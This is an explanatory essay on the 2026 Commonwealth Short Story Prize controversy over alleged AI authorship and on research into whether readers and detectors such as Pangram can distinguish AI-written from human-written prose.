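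Leith replied two days later in *AI paranoia has come for fiction*. He thought the story was "not much good" and said he could happily go without reading lines such as "her laugh is bright as zinc". Other writers agreed with him about the prose. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes the Booker Prize winner Marlon James mocking "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", and Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, complaining that none of the metaphors serve the characters or the narrative. But Leith said there is a lot of writing like this and people have produced most of it, so a bad simile doesn't show that a machine wrote the story. He said the accusations were hunches that social media had "laundered into certainty", and that unless Nazir confessed, nobody would probably ever know whether they were true.

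Leith then offered an explanation for the prize that holds whether or not Nazir used AI. Chatbots asked for literary prose imitate its surface very well, with the "portentous cadences, look-at-me adjectives, solemnly poetic similes" of people trying to write finely. He thinks very few fiction critics are any good, and that the rest can recognise what passes for literary prose and praise it in vague, formulaic terms. His example was the Caribbean judge, Sharma Taylor, who wrote that Nazir's prose "pulses with a voice of restraint and quiet authority".

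One judge's blurb isn't much evidence about a whole profession, but others noticed the same thing. In an essay quoted at length by Global Voices, Lina Abushouk called the judges' vocabulary "entirely decorative" and argued that ideas of what "authentic" postcolonial prose sounds like are so fixed that a language model can reproduce it.

Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reread every winning story since 2012 to test the charge that they were formulaic. The stories shared some features, such as reflective characters and little plot, but Kejera found them too experimental to call formulaic. Kejera, who was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, had a stake in the answer. Kejera also suggests that some kinds of story do better than others because first readers, often volunteers, have to get through hundreds of entries quickly and lean towards stories whose scope they can grasp in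 a paragraph or two. If so, hurried reading may explain the results as much as bad taste does.

Qureshi had pointed to sentences of the form "not X, not Y, but Z" and to the word "hums". Readers call such features AI tells because they take them as signs of machine writing. Leith replied that the best-known tells, including antithesis and tricolon, are rhetorical structures that have been in use since Cicero. That argument works for anyone accused over a single sentence, but it is weaker for a story full of such figures, because a chatbot can use an ancient device much more often than most people do.

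Leith thought detectors were no better proof than readers' judgments. They produce false positives, labelling human writing as machine-made, and nobody can question them about how they reached a result. He compared them to a Magic 8 Ball, as he had compared ChatGPT in 2022. He relied on others' reports about detectors in general and didn't discuss any test of Pangram.

He was equally dismissive of publishers' schemes for certifying books as human-written, which he said amount to the author declaring "Scout's honour". Razmi Farook (2026), director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that until someone found a reliable way to detect AI, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". Leith thought this "wet" but probably the only possible conclusion. He ended gloomily because he thinks AI is destroying trust.

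Nazir says he wrote the story. In a LinkedIn post he called detectors "completely unreliable" and said they make mistakes on "highly polished human prose". He told the Observer that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and edits very little by keyboard.

His critics also cite other evidence. Hosein says Nazir has admitted that AI modified his author photograph, and Kejera notes that he has publicly praised language models. Nazir's biography called him "prolific", but Lovelace, in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*, could find only two self-published books by him. Those books date from 2018 and 2019, so he was publishing before ChatGPT existed, though that doesn't show who wrote the story either.

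### Replies from Ian Leslie and Henry Oliver

Leith had reached much the same conclusion as Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of Granta, the literary magazine that carried the winning stories online. She had said that perhaps "we never will know" whether the story was an instance of AI plagiarism. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, thought it "almost certainly" came from ChatGPT. In *Why Writers Should Use AI More*, Leslie (2026) called Leith one of Britain's best critics but found his attitude and Rausing's "bewilderingly passive".

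Leslie accepted that no single tell is infallible, but argued that AI writing is unmistakable when so many occur together. He thought that reading the story was enough to make AI the reasonable assumption, and that Pangram's result confirmed it. Leith had already explained why he trusted neither readers' hunches nor detectors, but he hadn't addressed the argument about many tells occurring together.

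The two men also wanted different standards of proof. Leslie asked what a sensible reader should believe, while Leith wanted evidence that would survive a legal challenge. Prize organisers need something closer to Leith's standard before they call a named writer a fraud.

In his best point, which Leith hadn't considered, Leslie asked whether anyone running the prize had talked to Nazir about the story or tried to find the books in his biography. The foundation said on 19 May that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* adds that the prize asks for proof of birth and nationality. But a birth certificate can't show how someone wrote a story, and a writer who had cheated would presumably deny it. Leith had gone from the failings of detectors to trust without asking what drafts or an interview might show.

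Leslie also suspected that literary people are slow to recognise a chatbot's prose because they hardly use chatbots. He suggested that writers ask one to write its own version of a scene from a favourite novel, to become familiar with its style. The suspicion is less fair to Leith than to most critics, since he gave ChatGPT much the same exercise in 2022, although the models have changed a great deal since.

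The critic Henry Oliver made the same complaint in *The literary world needs to wake up!*, published in The Common Reader. He compared opposing AI without trying it to opposing the internet without ever logging on. Granta had asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story and reported its answer that the text was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Oliver, like Leslie, thought that asking Claude at all was a sign that the people involved didn't know what they were doing.

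Oliver disagreed with Leslie about whether readers could ever care about a story a machine wrote. Leslie thought such a story could be good only in the most superficial sense. Oliver answered that "we are running that experiment" and pointed out that many readers of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel whose publisher had dropped it over AI use, hadn't noticed or hadn't minded. He wondered what would happen when a great writer trained a model of their own.

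Leith's column doesn't address that question, but in 2024 he defended Rie Kudan's disclosed use of ChatGPT, arguing that a novel's origins don't make it any worse. His view of quality seems closer to Oliver's than to Leslie's. But he had also told his newsletter's readers not to touch the tools "with a disinfected plastic wand", which is hard to reconcile with Oliver's advice to writers.

Leith doesn't object to every use of AI. In *How AI is unlocking the mysteries of history* (November 2026), he welcomed its ability to read old manuscripts, and the column's standfirst calls it "exciting" that proofs buried in the "squiggles" of great figures can now come to light. A month earlier, The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reported that Carter Church had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded Napoleonic order of 1809 in six hours. This use of AI gives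 people more to read and doesn't put anybody's authorship in doubt, so the column is consistent with Leith's objections to Goodwin and Preston.

### The foundation's review

In June the foundation did more or less what Leslie had asked. Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) reports that the foundation questioned all five regional winners about how they worked and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It didn't use a detector, because of concerns about consent and artistic ownership. The foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. The Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* says that he appeared in a film with the other regional winners, which refutes a rumour, repeated by Leith as a joke, that he might not exist.

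The review counts in Nazir's favour and shows that a prize can do more than rely on a detector or the writer's word. The Global Voices article, published before the review ended, had compared proving authorship to a thesis hearing, where someone who can defend the work articulately has probably written it. But the foundation was investigating its own prize, and its statement doesn't describe what was in the drafts. A cheat could also, with some effort, fake a set of drafts from a chatbot's text. As Leith predicted, nobody can know for certain without a confession.

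He was also right to worry about trust, since the review didn't restore it everywhere. Granta at first said it would keep the stories online until the foundation reached a conclusion. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Granta then ended the arrangement under which it had published the winners since 2012. The foundation stands by its decision, but the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) says the 2027 competition won't open until January so that the foundation can review the rules.

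In October the Caine Prize, for African fiction, had a similar dispute. Accusers again relied largely on Pangram, and Kejera reports that they also cited the story's "stereotypes about African life common among outsiders". Critics could make the same complaint about plenty of human writers. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) reports that the prize's review found "no evidence" of generative AI use, and Kundizeza kept the award.

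## Experiments on whether readers and detectors can tell

Researchers have tested versions of three of Leith's claims about machine writing, though mostly on texts shorter and plainer than a prize-winning story. In 2022 he wrote that ChatGPT lacked tone, diction, cadence and irony, which comes close to saying that it had no style. In his May 2026 column on the Commonwealth prize, he added that the human eye probably can't pick out AI writing, and that detectors "throw out false positives left, right and centre".

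### Whether machine writing lacks style

The best-known experiment seems to go against Leith. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used ChatGPT-3.5, the generation of model Leith had tried, to write short poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Whitman, Dickinson and Plath. They kept the first five poems it produced for each poet, regardless of quality. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five of these imitations and five real poems by the same poet, and guessed which were which. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, gives their accuracy as 46.6 per cent, slightly below chance.

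Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Nature Asia reports that those who believed a poem was AI-generated rated it lower on 13 of them, regardless of who wrote it. Those who did not know who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from an AI.

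Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, examined the poems and found them easy to tell apart. ChatGPT had written 42 of its 50 poems in four-line stanzas, and all five of its Whitman imitations rhyme, though Whitman seldom rhymed. Davis sorted about 88 per cent of the poems correctly with a simple rule about stanza and rhyme. He thinks the readers failed because they had the wrong idea of what machine verse was like, and that seeing a few examples first would have corrected it, but he didn't test this. About 90 per cent of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less, but the more experienced ones did not do measurably better.

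Davis compares ChatGPT to "a supremely untalented poet" who had read only a one-sentence summary of each writer. He also found that ChatGPT had copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, a line of Byron and a stanza of Dickinson. This makes Leith's report of getting existing poems back more believable. But Davis is a little too harsh about the imitations. Three of the five Dickinson poems alternate lines of four and three beats, as she often did, although one of them opens with her own stanza.

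The preference for the AI poems isn't strong evidence of their quality either. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. They were unenthusiastic about a sonnet by Donne, and some praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a better test of Leith's claim because it used trained readers as well as general ones. For the study, 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

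The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions into that author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating. Training each copy and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81.

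The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| Readers | How the AI learned the style | AI closer to the author's style | AI better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompting | 29% | 27% |
| General | Prompting | 51% | 57% |
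| MFA-trained | Fine-tuning | 74% | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuning | 80% | 70% |

The paper states its main results as odds ratios, and the percentages for prompting follow from them. These ratios can sound more dramatic than they are. The trained readers' odds ratio of 8.16 for the style of the fine-tuned models is the odds of choosing the AI passage (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74), so it doesn't mean that they chose the AI passage eight times as often.

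In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers largely agreed with Leith when the AI was only prompted, which is how he tested ChatGPT. General readers had no clear preference on style and slightly preferred the AI on quality, though they barely agreed with one another. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing. In interviews, the trained writers said that discovering this preference had caused an "identity crisis" and shaken their confidence in their own taste.

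The fine-tuning result rests on only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. The comparison was also uneven, since the human writers worked from 20 extracts while each model had trained on everything its author had published. And a good 450-word passage written to a detailed outline doesn't show that a model could write a good novel. But the passages are long enough to show diction and cadence, and trained readers thought the AI versions captured them better.

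Chatbots also have recognisable styles when they aren't given an author to imitate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which company's model had written each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no model tested got above 35 per cent for the other companies' texts. These models have style if style means the choices that distinguish one piece of writing from another, regardless of quality.

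The experiment contradicts the general claim that machine writing lacks style. It supports the narrower claim that, in the opinion of trained writers, prompted models from 2024 wrote worse than trained writers.

### Whether the human eye can spot it

The evidence supports Leith better on ordinary readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether short self-descriptions were written by AI and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent.

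In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that these frequent users are much better at spotting AI text. The researchers hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles in five rounds of 60. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a model had written the other half from the same headlines and subtitles. In the first round, four people who rarely used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles but also 52 per cent of the human ones. They were close to guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

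Five people who often used chatbots in writing and editing work caught 93 per cent of the AI articles in that round and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones. Across all five rounds, their majority vote misjudged one of the 300 articles. The vote stayed accurate even when the researchers paraphrased the AI articles, or gave the model a guide to the clues the five had used and told it to avoid them.

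Frequent use isn't enough to make someone an expert, though. Russell and colleagues found one of the five experts in a pilot study, then tested another ten experienced users, of whom only four passed. The first round was also part of the entry test, so its scores overstate the experts' accuracy, but the later rounds used new articles. Individuals were much less reliable than the group. One caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI reasoning model, and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the round that used Claude. Leith therefore has good reason to distrust one confident person on social media.

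The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 per cent. The structures included "it's not just this, it's this" and lists of three, the antithesis and tricolon that Leith traced back to Cicero. He is right that these devices are old, but the experts also noticed invented-sounding quotations, vague conclusions and other clues. Their success supports Ian Leslie's argument that many tells together are stronger evidence than any one of them.

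It's unclear whether the result carries over to fiction. In the pilot, five readers judged 30 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 30 AI versions. The four non-experts caught 62.5 per cent of the AI stories, and the one expert, judging from the averages, caught about 97 per cent. But the Reddit stories were full of slang, capitals and abbreviations that the model hadn't been prompted to imitate, so the task was easier than judging edited literary fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite New Yorker reporting in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell imitations by fine-tuned models from human prose.

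Human and AI poetry seem even harder to tell apart. After the poetry workshop in *Creating a digital poet*, the researchers showed 50 humanities students and graduates poems by the model and by established poets. The readers judged 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the machine's to be human. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew both poetry and AI writing correctly identified 45 per cent of the AI poems and 43 per cent of the human ones. Russell and colleagues selected their readers by testing them first, but neither of these studies did, so some people could still be good at telling the difference.

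Experiments support Leith's second claim for most readers but contradict it for a few practised ones reading articles. The claim has barely been tested on edited literary fiction, which is what he was writing about.

### How Pangram works and how often it is wrong

Older detectors often relied on perplexity, flagging text that was too predictable. Pangram learns from examples instead. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) and *DAMAGE* (2025), both from the company, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

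1. Take a text by a person, such as a student essay.
2. Ask a language model to give it a title, then to write a new essay of the same length under that title. The company calls the result a "synthetic mirror".
3. Train a classifier on many such pairs. Topic and length are about the same on both sides, so it has to rely on other differences.
4. Run the classifier on a much larger pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
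5. Make mirrors of those texts, add both versions to the training set and train again.

The last two steps are meant to reduce false positives by giving the classifier more training on the human writing it is most likely to misclassify.

Detectors have a bad reputation partly because a 2023 Stanford study found them biased against people writing English as a second language. Kejera still cites that finding against detectors in general. Non-native writers may use more common words and simpler sentences, which a detector based on perplexity could easily mistake for a machine's. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram's May 2026 version makes fewer such mistakes than earlier ones and has an overall false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent.

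Several audits have since tested detectors on human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from before 2020, including 1,000 from novels. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages, a third of them fiction, by 99 established authors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period. The studies by Russell and colleagues and by Desai and colleagues also tested detectors on their human texts.

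| Study | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 articles | 3 | GPTZero: 1 |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | Almost none | RoBERTa, an open-source detector: many |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | GPTZero: 0; Originality.ai: 19 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | An open detector: 1,593 |
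| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents | 0 | Gemini 4 Carbon, a general chatbot model: 1 |

The choice of detector matters. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago summary of Jabarian and Imas's audit, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that some detectors in the Guild's test recognised every human text and others got every one wrong. So Leith's description fits some products very well.

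The evidence on fiction is thinner than the totals suggest. Jabarian and Imas took their novels from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, whose prose may be easy to tell from a chatbot's. Epoch AI's 165 passages of fiction are more like prize entries, and Pangram flagged none of them, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. The 9,687 documents give a much tighter limit, about 0.03 per cent, though they cover many kinds of English writing and one of the paper's authors works for Pangram. Epoch AI doesn't report separately on Caribbean or African writers, whose work was at issue in the two prize disputes.

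The false positive rate can also depend on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found many more false positives when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. Epoch AI would also have counted "mixed" verdicts on its human passages as errors, but Pangram returned none.

Leith's complaint that nobody can question a detector is weaker now, because current chatbots match Pangram's accuracy and give reasons. Desai and colleagues say that Granta, which people mocked for asking Claude about the winning story, was "just a few months early". But the reasons a chatbot gives don't always determine its verdict. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it was earlier than 2022, but when the researchers changed the dates in 190 documents to 2026, the model changed at most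 four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose.

### What a flag proves about one story

If people had written all 7,806 entries for the 2026 Commonwealth prize, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 78 of them. A detector with a rate of 0.01 per cent, which Pangram advertises, would wrongly flag about one. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint takes Pangram's rate to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of having been written by a person.

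That is a mistake, because the rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags. The share of flagged texts that are human also depends on how many AI texts were checked. The next table uses invented numbers of AI entries and assumes that the detector catches 97 per cent of them, as Pangram did in Desai and colleagues' tests.

| AI entries among the 7,806 | Flagged entries that are human, at a 1% rate | At a 0.01% rate |
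|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 45% |
| 100 | 44% | 0.8% |

If cheating is at all common, a flag from a detector that performs as well as Pangram did in its best results is strong evidence. It still can't settle a particular case, because the false-positive rate is an average and detectors wrongly flag some kinds of writing more often than others. Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's blog passages but 10 per cent of the fiction. Leith thinks that people straining after fine writing produce much the same prose as a chatbot. If he's right, the human stories that impress prize judges may be more likely than most to be flagged, but no audit in the table tested that.

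Good detectors also sometimes disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different answers on 118 of 1,000 articles. A clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since Pangram caught only 3 per cent of the passages from fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence conflicted in the Caine Prize case. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the detector Pangram flagged all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's story except an excerpt from another author's poem. That exception makes a random error seem less likely, though something in Kundizeza's own style could also explain the result. The prize cleared him after interviewing him and analysing the metadata of his drafts, which detectors don't examine.

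The experiments contradict Leith's third claim for Pangram, the detector that accusers relied on in both disputes, but support it for several weaker detectors. He is right, however, that a detector's result alone is not certain enough to justify calling a named writer a cheat.
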